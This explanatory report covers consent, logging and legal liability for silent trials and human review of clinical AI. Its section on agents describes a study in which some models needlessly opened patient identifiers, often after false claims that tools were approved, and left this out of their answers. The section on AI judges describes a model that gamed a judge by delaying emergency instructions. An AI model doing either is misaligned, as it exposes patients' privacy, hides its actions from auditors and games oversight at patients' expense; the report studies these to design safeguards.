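A study that qualifies for this exemption may still need ethics review and consent under other FDA rules. Before 2024, FDA regulations allowed researchers to go without consent only in some life-threatening situations, in emergency research and, with a presidential waiver, in certain military operations. FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) added 21 CFR 50.22, which took effect on 22 January 2024. This section lets a review board waive consent for a minimal-risk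 study under five conditions that match those of the Common Rule. It mainly formalized a practice the FDA already tolerated, as the agency had said in 2017 that it would not object to most such waivers.

The FDA's rules have no equivalent of the Common Rule's broad exemptions for research on records. A silent trial could therefore be exempt from the Common Rule and still need a committee to waive consent under the FDA's rules.

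### What do the European Union and other countries require?

In the European Union, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. The Medical Device Regulation defines a clinical investigation as a systematic investigation that involves one or more human subjects and assesses a device's safety or performance. A silent trial assesses performance, but it is less clear whether patients are subjects when a model processes data that their doctors collected anyway.

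If the trial is a clinical investigation, it needs ethics review and, as a rule, informed consent. The regulation allows exceptions to consent in emergencies but, unlike the American rules, has no general waiver for minimal-risk studies. A manufacturer that wants to use the results to get the device onto the market must also apply to the national authority. If the trial is not a clinical investigation, it falls under national research law and data protection law, which can allow researchers to use health data without consent if safeguards are in place. Before starting, a team should get the authority's written view on whether the trial is a clinical investigation.

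The EU's AI Act excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research, and also research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. The second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and running a model on live patients can fairly be described as such testing. Article 60 requires informed consent for real-world testing. As adopted in 2024, however, the article applies to a list of high-risk uses that includes emergency patient triage, and leaves the testing of AI in medical devices to the device rules.

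Under the 2024 text, the requirements for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, and extending Article 60 to medical devices. The dates and testing rules for a planned study therefore depend on the amended text.

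In the United Kingdom, the Health Research Authority distinguishes research from service evaluation and clinical audit, which do not need review by a research ethics committee. A hospital that only wants to know how well a tool serves its own patients may be doing a service evaluation. Researchers in England and Wales who need confidential patient information without consent can apply for permission under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. A manufacturer that plans a clinical investigation of a device that lacks the required marking must notify the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency at least 60 days in advance. Here too, the team has to determine whether a silent run counts as such an investigation.

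Kenya's device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so Agweyu and colleagues did not need its permission for their trial. An ethics committee, two counties and the national science commission did approve the trial, but they may not have the engineers to examine a software update or a faulty connection to the record system.

The board may decide differently about similar tools in future. *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the board is drafting rules for medical software, including AI that helps clinicians make decisions. Developers would have to show that their training data represent different kinds of patients and that they tested the system properly before its use. A silent trial in Kenyan clinics would be a natural way to provide that evidence, so the rules could lead to more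 hidden outputs and more scrutiny of them.

### Three ways of asking patients

The Boston study and the two Penda studies all had ethics approval, but patients agreed to very different things.

| | Boston study | Penda quality study | Penda trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What patients agreed to | This study, in writing | Research use of their data, on a general form | This study, in writing |
| What they learned about AI | They chatted with it | The form does not mention AI | A tool using AI would assist clinicians |
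| What stayed hidden | AMIE's management plan | Alerts in the comparison group | Which group the patient was in |
| What refusing meant | No chat with AMIE | Visit left out of the analysis | Visit left out of the trial |

In Boston, patients signed an electronic consent form and a separate authorization to use their health information. Brodeur and colleagues report that the invitation explained the risks and said that refusing would not affect anyone's care. The clinicians received an information sheet. Written consent was the obvious choice because patients had to spend time talking to an experimental chatbot.

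Patients who consent to the chat have not automatically consented to the hidden plan. Under the Common Rule, a consent form should state, when appropriate, whether patients will receive clinically relevant results about themselves and under what conditions. For AMIE, one sentence would be enough: "The system will also write a treatment plan that neither you nor your doctor will see and that researchers will not read until weeks after your visit."

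Penda's quality study relied on a consent form that patients complete for ordinary care. The ethics committee judged the form sufficient partly because the data were collected routinely and patients' identities were removed before the analysis. Penda Health's *Patient Data Consent Form* asks for permission to use such data in research, for example to study how improvements to the electronic health record affect care. That example describes AI Consult accurately, but few patients would guess that it meant a language model commenting on their diagnosis. The published form is undated, so patients in early 2025 may have agreed to different wording.

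On the same form, Penda promises to tell patients, "where applicable", about significant research findings that may affect their health or treatment. It also says it will share results only in aggregate, so the promise probably refers to general discoveries. But a patient could reasonably take it to mean somebody would tell them about a red alert in their own case. A clinic that intends to leave alerts unread should tell patients explicitly that this won't happen.

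Patients had agreed to the general form in 77.7% of the 52,409 eligible visits. Korom and colleagues left the other 11,664 visits out of the analysis, and patients could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study ended. But Penda switched the tool on or put it in shadow mode for each officer, not for each patient, so a patient who had not agreed could apparently still see an officer who used AI Consult, or be the subject of a hidden alert.

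The later trial was more open, in that research assistants told patients before the consultation that an AI tool would assist clinicians, and obtained written consent. Guardians consented for patients under 18, and patients aged 12 to 17 also had to agree. Patients did not learn whether their own officer had the tool, because knowing could have influenced their answers in the follow-up calls.

Researchers can obtain consent honestly without telling patients which group they are in, as long as patients know that there are two groups. Telling every patient that AI will assist their clinician would be false for the half whose officers worked without it. "Your clinician may or may not have help from an AI tool" is accurate and does not reveal the patient's group. In this trial, patients who refused probably could not avoid the AI if their officer had it, because officers kept their assigned version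 throughout their shifts.

The trial also sought consent from the clinical officers, and the team excluded 570 patients whose officers had not given it. Officers' consent also matters when outputs are hidden, because an alert about a missed diagnosis is information about the officer as well as the patient, and the officer has an interest in knowing that the log exists.

### Should patients know about a silent trial?

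Defenders of a consent waiver point out that a silent trial does not change anyone's care. Asking for consent would take staff time, might worry patients about a tool that cannot affect them, and could distort the results if patients who refuse differ from those who agree.

The size of the distortion depends on how many people refuse and how different they are. Suppose a model detects 80% of cases among patients who agree but only 50% among those who don't. If 3% of the patients with the condition are missing, its true sensitivity is:

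0.97 × 0.80 + 0.03 × 0.50 = 0.791

The trial would report 80% when the true figure is 79%, which hardly matters. If 22% are missing, the true figure is about 73%, and the trial would overstate the model's performance by about seven points.

In the trial at Penda, where somebody explained the study in person, 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (3%) declined. In the quality study there, 22% of eligible visits lacked the general consent, though some of those patients may never have completed the form rather than refused. Asking patients in person can therefore produce less bias than a general form, but it takes much more staff time.

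Requiring formal consent can also exclude the patients who are most important to a study. The Penda trial excluded people too mentally impaired to consent and those who needed immediate emergency treatment. A silent trial of a sepsis model with the same exclusions would miss many of the sickest patients. In the Boston study, 51% of the participants were under 50, while more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits were by people over 60. This gap shows how far volunteers can differ from a clinic's usual patients, though the need for a computer may explain part of it.

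*Ethical standards for AI clinical trials*, a summary by AIM, an American research group on AI in medicine, argues that patients should at least know when an AI under investigation informs decisions about them. The group accepts that many AI trials will qualify for a waiver of consent, but it objects that patients could then take part in a trial that affects their care without knowing it. Researchers also do not yet fully understand how clinicians and AI influence each other or how to reduce the risks.

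This group uses "silent" to mean that patients don't know about the AI, even though their clinicians may be using it. Its argument is about trials that may affect clinical decisions, such as Penda's first study, where half of the officers saw the alerts. The argument does not directly apply to a model whose outputs nobody involved in care sees, but it would apply if such a trial had an escalation rule, because some of the warnings would then change care.

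The argument from poorly understood risks may support stricter consent rules than the group wants. If researchers cannot tell how risky a trial is, a committee should hesitate to call the risk minimal, and without that finding it could not waive consent. Disclosure also does little to protect patients' right to decide who or what influences their care if they cannot refuse.

A simpler reason to disclose a fully silent trial is that the hospital is using patients' records to test a product and has no good reason to keep that secret. Some university hospitals already tell incoming patients that researchers may review their records, and others let them refuse. Adding a line about AI would take little effort. The notice should say that staff will not see the model's warnings, because a patient who reads only that an AI is monitoring the ward may feel safer than they are.

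There is little evidence on what patients want. The 3% refusal rate at Penda suggests that most people accept AI that may help their clinician, at least when they are already at the clinic and a research assistant asks them. Most of the Toronto families who answered the kidney team's questionnaire also favoured AI. But neither finding shows how patients feel about a correct warning that nobody reads. A hospital could ask patients about this in a short survey before the trial and give the answers to the ethics committee.

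On balance, a public notice and a way to opt out seem enough for a fully silent trial of an unproven model. When some clinicians see the outputs and others don't, researchers should tell each patient about the study, even if the committee waives written consent. When patients talk to the AI themselves, as in Boston, they should give written consent that also covers anything the study will withhold from them.

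### What should the protocol contain?

An ethics committee can only judge hidden outputs that it knows about. The Common Rule gives it a good reason to ask, since a research plan must, when appropriate, provide for monitoring the collected data to keep patients safe. A log of warnings is collected data. The committee should require the protocol to include:

- a list of everything the system will produce, including drafts and scores below the warning threshold, with the people who will see each item
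- the care that patients would receive without the study, and whether anyone will lose access to a tool they already have
- the evidence so far that the outputs are right, and the result at which the team will stop hiding them
- an escalation rule, or the reasons for not having one
- the exact words that patients and clinicians will read about the hidden outputs
- the person who can link an output to a patient's name, and how quickly they can do it
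- the changes that require new approval, such as a different model or a decision to show outputs to clinicians.

The evidence about the model's accuracy is the most likely to go out of date, because the trial keeps adding to it. Under the Common Rule, minimal-risk research that qualifies for expedited review, which the chair can carry out alone, does not normally need yearly review. A silent trial could therefore run for years on its first approval unless the committee sets an end date or asks for a report after a fixed number of warnings.

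Members may also need help judging what they read. A US committee needs only five members, and none of them has to know about software. The committee can invite an outside expert, who may advise but not vote. A committee reviewing a hidden sepsis model could ask an engineer whether the outputs will stay out of the record, and ask an intensive care nurse what a typical warning would mean for the patient.

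Researchers normally need the committee's approval before changing a study, but the Common Rule lets them make a change without waiting if it is necessary to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to a patient. It also leaves physicians free to give emergency care as far as other laws permit. A US team therefore cannot use an approved protocol to justify keeping quiet about a patient who was clearly in immediate danger.

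## What should be logged, and who may read it?

The software has to make a log entry every time the model runs, because a protocol can list who ought to see each output but can't show who did. A log detailed enough to explain a patient's death also contains very sensitive patient data and a record of what each clinician did.

### What one entry should contain

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common logging format, MedLog, and reports on its use with four tools in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. MedLog's nine fields are a header (the time and an event number), the model version, the user, the patient, the inputs, intermediate material such as reasoning, the outputs, the outcome and any feedback.

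The hypothetical entry below is for a sepsis model on a hospital ward. It includes a display field, which is not one of MedLog's nine fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and time | No. 88213, 14 March, 02:10 |
| Patient | Code 4471 |
| Model version and settings | Sepsis model 3.2, alert threshold 0.60 |
| Input as it stood | Heart rate 118 and blood pressure 96/58 at 02:05; lactate 1.4 at 09:30 the previous day |
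| Output | Risk 0.71, red alert |
| Displayed, and to whom | Not displayed (shadow mode) |
| Reader's action | None |
| Later outcome | Antibiotics at 05:40, intensive care at 06:15 |

For a language model, the version field should also hold the full prompt. Without a version in each entry, nobody could separate the results of the two Gemini models used in Boston.

The input field should record the time of each measurement as well as its value. An intensive care unit in Bern used MedLog with BEACON, a model that warns of failing circulation or breathing. Among patients whose circulation failed within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. BEACON had apparently learned to associate a lack of recent tests with low risk, because doctors order fewer tests when they are not worried. A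 doctor could mistake the falling score for a sign that the patient was improving, and the team could not have found the fault without the test times.

The Bern team stored pointers to the hospital's database instead of copying the inputs, to save space. This also keeps sensitive data in one place. But if someone later corrects a laboratory value, the pointer may lead to the corrected value instead of the one the model used, so the database has to keep both.

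MedLog creates an entry when the model starts and adds the rest later, so a trace remains even if the model crashes. But a tool that monitored tetanus patients in a Vietnamese hospital created an entry only when its predicted probability passed 50%. If a patient got worse and there was no entry, no one could tell from the log alone whether the score had been low or the tool had stopped working.

The outcome is usually logged last. At Stanford, *DEPLOYR* saves each prediction with the patient's identifier, the time and the inputs in a hospital-run database, and a separate program adds the outcome once it is known. An action that follows an alert may not be a response to it. In Bern, doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of new circulation alarms, compared with 60% at other times. They may have been responding to the alarm or to the same deterioration that triggered it.

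### Did somebody ignore the warning, or did nobody see it?

Without the display field, the invented entry would contain a red alert at 02:10, no action, and a patient in intensive care four hours later. It would look as if somebody had ignored the warning, and the hospital might retrain the night staff. The field makes clear that nobody on the ward could have seen the alert, so the hospital should instead ask why the study had no escalation rule.

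The missing field would also distort totals. Suppose a model raises 200 alerts and staff act on 80. They seem to have ignored 120, or 60%. But if 90 of those 200 alerts never appeared on a screen, staff ignored only 30 of the 110 they could have seen, or 27%.

After the Bern team found that 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, it stopped sending those alarms to doctors. BEACON still generates them, so a log that doesn't record whether an alarm was shown would make it look as if doctors were ignoring them.

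The label "ignored" can be misleading even if the alert was displayed. The Vietnamese team classed an alert as "handled" if the clinician interacted with it on the screen and as "ignored" otherwise. A doctor who read the alert and went straight to the bedside would be counted as ignoring it. Clinicians "ignored" more alerts about the most severely ill patients, perhaps because they already knew how ill they were. The alerts also went to a study clinician who was not treating the patient, so the figures don't measure how the treating doctors would have responded.

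A log should record separately when the system sent an output, when the output appeared on a screen, and who opened it and when. Someone may open an output without reading it, but the log would at least show whom to ask.

### Data that an agent opens and never mentions

Some AI tools are agents, which choose what information to retrieve. An agent may open a patient's address and phone number while answering a question about kidney function, then leave them out of its answer. Someone who reads only the answer can't tell that the agent opened them.

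Lee, Banerjee and Lee's *Accessed, never disclosed* (November 2026) tested five language models on nine tasks using 100 invented patient records. Two of the models' tools returned clinical facts, and a third returned names, addresses, social security numbers and other identifiers. The identifiers were fake values that the researchers could search for in the models' answers. Five of the nine tasks, such as checking for drug interactions, required no identifiers.

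The table gives the results for those five tasks. It leaves out an extreme condition in which the model had instructions to use every tool.

| Model | Opened identifiers | Opened them and left them out of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

The rates for the first three models would probably be much lower in ordinary use, because most of the requests were worded to encourage a model to open identifiers. These three did so in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials when the user simply asked for the task, but in 43% to 76% when the user falsely claimed that every tool had been approved.

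A strict written policy reduced the needless access in these three models but did not end it. In between 48% and 93% of the remaining cases, the answer contained no identifier, so an audit of the answers would have missed the access.

Checking each request before the tool ran worked better. Claude Opus 4.8 judged requests that DeepSeek had made under the strict policy. It blocked all 1,356 needless requests and wrongly blocked 22 of 3,832 necessary ones. But its instructions included the same rule used to label the tasks, and a hospital's tasks are rarely so clear-cut. Identifiers also appear in ordinary clinical notes, so an agent can't avoid them just by not using one tool.

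Needless access to patient records can be legal. Lee and colleagues point out that HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard exempts treatment and sets access by staff role, without a review of each request. They propose a stricter rule that a hospital could choose to set for its agents. To enforce it, the hospital must log every tool the agent uses, the records it opens and the task it is doing. The agent should also have its own account, so that its access isn't logged under a nurse's name.

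### How the Boston transcripts reached Google

Companies often want to see the logs of their own products. In the Boston study, the hospital temporarily stored the chat transcripts in its own secure cloud storage. A hospital team member then removed the identifying information by hand, following HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, which lists 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and most dates. Brodeur and colleagues report that a second person, affiliated with both the hospital and Google Research, checked the transcripts before they went to Google through another secure storage area.

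A careful human reader can catch identifying details that a simple search would miss, such as a patient mentioning that she is the only vet in a small town. But the second reader is looking for the few identifying details that remain, and people are bad at spotting rare items. Someone with no tie to Google would also have been a better choice, since the check determines what Google may see.

Manual removal is practical for 100 chats but not for a large service. If the two readers spend a combined ten minutes on each transcript, 100 transcripts would take about 17 hours and 40,000 would take almost 6,700 hours.

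AMIE also had to process each message as the patient typed it, before anyone could remove a name. The study's account of data security covers the stored transcripts but not the servers that ran the model or the separately stored hidden management plans. A hospital's contract with a vendor should cover all three, including what the servers keep and which of the vendor's employees can read it.

A company doesn't always need its own copy of the records. The Bern team replaced patients' names with codes and sent the encrypted records to a secure research environment at ETH Zurich, a university. A hospital could let a vendor's engineers work in such an environment, or run the vendor's analysis itself and send back only the totals.

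A vendor allowed to read logs to find faults may also want to train its next model on them. Noori and colleagues see this as a major benefit, because logged errors and feedback show where a model needs improvement. But a patient who agreed to a study has not necessarily agreed to help build a product, so the consent form and the contract should cover training separately. Training is also hard to undo, because deleting a log entry does not remove what a model has learned from it. Some attacks can reveal whether a particular person's data were used in training.

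The display field is important here too, because it shows which outcomes an alert may have changed.

### Does a research-only output belong in the medical record?

A hidden output usually doesn't belong in the patient's record, because nobody used it to care for the patient. HIPAA gives patients a right to see their "designated record set", which includes medical and billing records and other records that the hospital uses to make decisions about them. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping outputs that inform care in the medical record and storing only pointers to them in the AI log, so that the log stays outside both the legal medical record and the designated record set.

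This works only while the log plays no part in care. If a physician reads a hidden sepsis warning and phones the ward, the warning has influenced a decision, wherever it is stored. The medical record should then include the warning, the time of the call and what the staff did. Otherwise the next doctor will see that the patient was given antibiotics but find no recorded reason.

The right of access under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, so it normally includes a hidden score that the hospital can link to a patient. National law can limit this right if access would seriously impair research. In the United States, a hospital can suspend access during research that includes treatment if the patient agreed to this when consenting and regains the right afterwards.

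Noori and colleagues would also let patients download log entries along with their other health data. The end of the study is a sensible time to release hidden outputs to them. A bare "risk 0.71" would frighten some people and mean nothing to others, so the hospital should also say how often such warnings were right.

### What the law requires of logs

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. A medical AI's log could therefore meet the general duty without recording whether an output was displayed, although it would be hard to monitor how people use the tool without that information.

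The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using a high-risk system to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out a matching duty for providers. If the vendor stores the only copy, the hospital may not control any logs, so it should secure access in the contract.

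Six months is too short a time to keep logs for some tools. The Amsterdam heart model predicts events over two years, so a hospital that deleted its log after six months would lose each prediction 18 months before it could check the result.

These duties do not apply yet. The postponement the Commission proposed in November 2025 became law in July 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage and, according to the law firm Cooley, on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

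The act also requires competent people to oversee high-risk systems. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove this oversight happens. It recommends specifying who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention and where problems are escalated. A hospital could put the reviewer's name in each log entry and the rest in a written procedure.

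HIPAA requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information, but it does not list what an AI log must contain. The GDPR, by contrast, bars organisations from keeping identifiable data for longer than their purpose requires.

### When another AI reads the log

One vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*). Nobody can read millions of log entries, so teams increasingly use an AI judge, a model that grades another system's outputs against written criteria.

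Their article, also from November 2026, distinguishes three uses of a judge's scores. A team can use them to learn how a system performs, to decide which outputs or prompts to use, or to train the model. They argue that in the second and third uses the judge becomes part of the intervention, because its blind spots affect what patients receive.

Suppose an AI writes notes from recorded consultations. With prompt A, it adds something false to 4% of notes and leaves something important out of 2%. With prompt B, it adds something false to 2% and leaves something important out of 6%. If no note has both faults, 6% of A's notes are faulty and 8% of B's are, but a judge that detects only false additions will score B higher.

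Such a judge is realistic. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight judge designs that were good at detecting added or altered facts but did little better than chance at noticing a missing one, which might be an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. In another study, a model trained on a judge's scores learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and make up the lost points with extra advice. It scored lower than the untrained model on physicians' criteria that the researchers had kept out of the training.

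The article reports no new experiment, and these studies did not measure harm to patients. Human graders have blind spots too, but a team can have an AI judge score thousands of versions of a prompt, and the more versions the team tries, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a blind spot in the judge.

The team should test the winning version of the prompt against the old one on cases it didn't use to choose the winner. Clinicians should grade the notes from both without knowing which version produced each note or how the judge scored it. If the team uses the results to revise the prompt, it needs new cases for the next test. For a small change that is easy to reverse, Abou Mrad and colleagues would accept a blinded comparison on stored cases followed by a monitored rollout.

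In the Boston study, a Gemini model graded AMIE's reasoning turn by turn, but only to inform the researchers. If Google used those grades to choose AMIE's next prompt, it could not also cite them as independent evidence that the new prompt was better.

A judge therefore needs separate log entries that record its version, full instructions, score and any decision based on that score. In an audit of three commercial note-writing tools, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

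### How much to keep

A hospital investigating harm may need the whole conversation, the exact inputs and the names of everyone who saw the output, but these are also the details that do the most damage if somebody steals or misuses the log.

Logging some sensitive details also protects patients. BEACON was less accurate at predicting failing circulation in women than in men (AUC 0.81 versus 0.87). The Bern team could not have found this gap if the log had left out patients' sex.

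Noori and colleagues suggest logging full details for every case during pilots and after updates, and later only for a sample of cases or for those that look risky. Sampling saves space but can hide problems in small groups. In New York, a model that predicts missed appointments produced 2.9 million log entries in eight months, but only 2,122 were for evening appointments. Patients missed 58.5% of those, while the model had predicted 31.7%. A random 1% sample would have included about 21 evening appointments, giving a 95% margin of error of about 21 percentage points, nearly as large as the 27-point gap between the predicted and actual rates.

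Saving details only when the model reports a high risk has a different weakness, because the most dangerous errors may be low scores for patients who are about to deteriorate. A hospital can avoid both problems by keeping a short entry for every output and deleting the bulky, sensitive parts sooner. One workable arrangement is:

| Part of the log | Who may read it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
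| Times, versions, outputs, display and actions, under a patient code | Quality and research teams | Until the outcome is known and the time for complaints has passed |
| Full inputs, conversations and reasoning | People investigating a particular case | Several months, or longer for slow diseases |
| Key linking codes to names | A few people outside the research team, reachable at night if there is an escalation rule | As long as a patient might need to be contacted |
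| Extract without identifiers | The vendor | The period set in the contract |

Once anyone reports possible harm, the relevant log entries should not be deleted, because the full conversation may be the only way to find out what went wrong.

The log also needs protection from the programs and people that use it. In MedLog, programs add entries through a write-only channel, so a faulty tool can't use that channel to read other patients' data. The system should also record every time a person opens the log.

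The log records clinicians' actions as well as the AI's, so who reads it matters to them. If managers use it to punish staff for ignoring alerts, staff may learn to click "acknowledged" without reading them. Noori and colleagues recommend giving clinicians a strong voice in governing the log. A hospital could start by agreeing with its clinicians that managers may see an individual's actions only when investigating a specific incident.

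## What does human review change in law, and who answers for harm?

A log can show whether a clinician saw an AI's output. If the patient was harmed, a court may have to decide how the clinician should have responded to that output, and whether the hospital or the developer shares the blame. Research rules no longer settle these questions once a tool is in routine care. Human review can exempt software from device regulation and messages from disclosure requirements, but the reviewer may become responsible for what they approve.

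### When does a clinician's review take software outside the device rules?

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device, so its developer can sell it without the FDA's authorization. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the four criteria that Congress set. The FDA (2026) issued the current text on 29 January to replace one that was three weeks old. It is final but not binding. Software has to meet all four criteria:

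- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or the waveform of an ECG.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- Its developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

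Because of the first criterion, a tool that reads chest X-rays is a device however carefully a radiologist checks it.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which data the software needs and how they built and tested it. The output should also show when patient data is missing or unexpected, such as when there is no recent blood test.

The FDA does not think software for urgent, critical decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules on software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the same software if the prediction were of a heart problem in the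 next 24 hours.

A sepsis alert is therefore probably a device. A red alert during an ordinary clinic visit, like those at Penda, is harder to classify because the officer has to act before the patient leaves but usually has several minutes to think. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

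The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends the clinician to be able to do. It doesn't require evidence that clinicians review the basis or catch errors when they do. If software meets all four criteria, the clinician's review largely replaces the regulator's. That is a lot to expect of clinicians, since those in the message experiment missed about two thirds of the planted errors.

Software that gives recommendations directly to patients remains a medical device, although the FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk products. This is true even if a physician watches a chatbot's conversations, because the patient still receives the advice directly. The developer of a system like g-AMIE, which sends its draft to a physician first, could argue that the system advises a professional.

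The FDA may give supervision a larger role. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a proposed risk scale that runs from giving information, through directing an action and acting under supervision, to acting autonomously. The FDA's discussion paper does not change policy. If the agency adopted the scale, a supervised device would presumably be rated less risky than an autonomous one, and the FDA would need to define how good the supervision has to be.

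### What does European law require of reviewers?

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer (the "provider") and the organisation using the system (the "deployer"). Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its outputs, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires a hospital using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to follow the instructions for use, and to suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk.

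A developer could not meet its duty just by writing "a physician must check every result" if the screen left out the information needed for the check, and a hospital could not meet its duty by naming a physician who has 20 seconds per case. These duties, like the act's logging duties, start only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The act will then impose fines for breaches, but it will not itself compensate an injured patient.

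Two other European rules already apply. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required chatbot developers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. The GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing.

Genuine human review takes a decision outside the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, but a signature may not be enough. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. The case was about a loan, and it is unclear how far it applies in medicine. If a hospital's nurses follow an AI's triage score almost every time, the score may count as an automated decision even though the nurses approve it.

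### When does review remove the duty to tell the patient?

In California, a clinician's review can determine whether a patient learns that an AI wrote a message. BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare* explains that AB 3030 has applied to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices since 1 January 2025. If they use generative AI to communicate clinical information to a patient, they must include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) adds that every such message needs the disclaimer, even if the patient has seen one before. Messages about appointments or bills don't need a disclaimer.

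*California AB 3030 Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services* (2024) exempts any message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" from its disclaimer requirement. Under this rule, g-AMIE's messages would need no disclaimer because a physician approves them before they go out, but Mo's would need one because the patient can read a message before the doctor does.

The exemption has a sensible rationale. A doctor who has checked a letter takes responsibility for it, and patients have never needed to know whether an assistant typed the first draft. But the law doesn't set a minimum time for the review or require evidence that it was effective. If the physicians in the message experiment had read their faulty drafts and sent them unedited to real patients in California, the patients would have received the errors with no notice that an AI had written the messages.

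LexBlog reports a concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises clinics to make sure review does not become a rubber stamp. The exemption gives clinics an incentive to approve messages quickly, since a brief review is enough to avoid the disclaimer. California could require clinics to record who reviewed each message and when. Alternatively, it could drop the exemption, since a one-line notice is easy to add.

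Other laws require disclosure even when a person reviews the AI's output. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients that they are using it. When the EU's duties for AI in emergency triage begin to apply, hospitals will have to tell patients that an AI is helping to make the decision, even if a nurse makes the final one.

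AB 3030 covers only what a clinic communicates to the patient. If a chatbot's treatment plan stays in a log, the law doesn't require the clinic to tell the patient that the plan exists.

### If the reviewer approved a wrong output

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused the harm by doing so. Courts compare a clinician with a reasonably careful colleague in the same situation. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it can also be negligent itself in choosing, installing or monitoring a tool. A developer may face claims for negligence, a defective product or misleading statements, though American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. Few courts have applied these rules to modern AI.

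When a clinician approves a wrong output, the clinician is the most obvious defendant, because the approval made the decision theirs. They could argue that a careful colleague would have made the same mistake, or that the screen did not show that a test was missing. In the second case, the hospital could be liable if it connected the tool badly, and the developer could be liable if the tool should have shown that the test was missing. If the error happened in a study, the research sponsor could also be liable for a poor protocol or for failing to act on earlier reports of the fault.

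The developer will probably reply that the clinician had the final say. *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, a 2023 opinion in an Alabama case published by Justia, shows how far this defence can go. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, had his heart checked at a clinic because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. Clinic staff did the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose staff entered them into its software. The software's report put his heart ultrasound measurements in the normal range. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner then told him in effect that he was healthy. He died less than three weeks later of a different congenital heart condition.

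One of the clinic's doctors had read the ECG and reviewed the report, but he testified that he believed nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. If he was right, the review could not have caught anything visible only on the film.

The Alabama Supreme Court upheld judgment for HeartWise on the negligence claim. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) attributes the developer's success to a licensing agreement that left final medical decisions to the doctors. The court also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise. There was substantial evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on the company's descriptions of its program, and its brochure had promised to shorten the search for the right diagnosis. A developer that leaves final decisions to doctors can therefore still face a fraud claim over what it tells patients.

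The court also sent the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors back to the lower court, which had dismissed them although they were not properly before it. The court didn't decide who was liable for the death. The software applied fixed screening rules, so the case is only a rough guide for cases about a language model that drafts a treatment plan.

### If the reviewer overrode a correct output

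Whether a clinician was negligent in overriding an AI output that proved correct depends on whether a careful colleague could have rejected it on the information available at the time. In the children's intensive care trial where only 4% of alerts were right, a nurse who checked the child, found nothing and dismissed the alert would have a good defence, but a radiologist who dismissed a clearly visible bleed that the AI had marked would not. A short note of the reason for an override could matter a great deal if the decision is later challenged.

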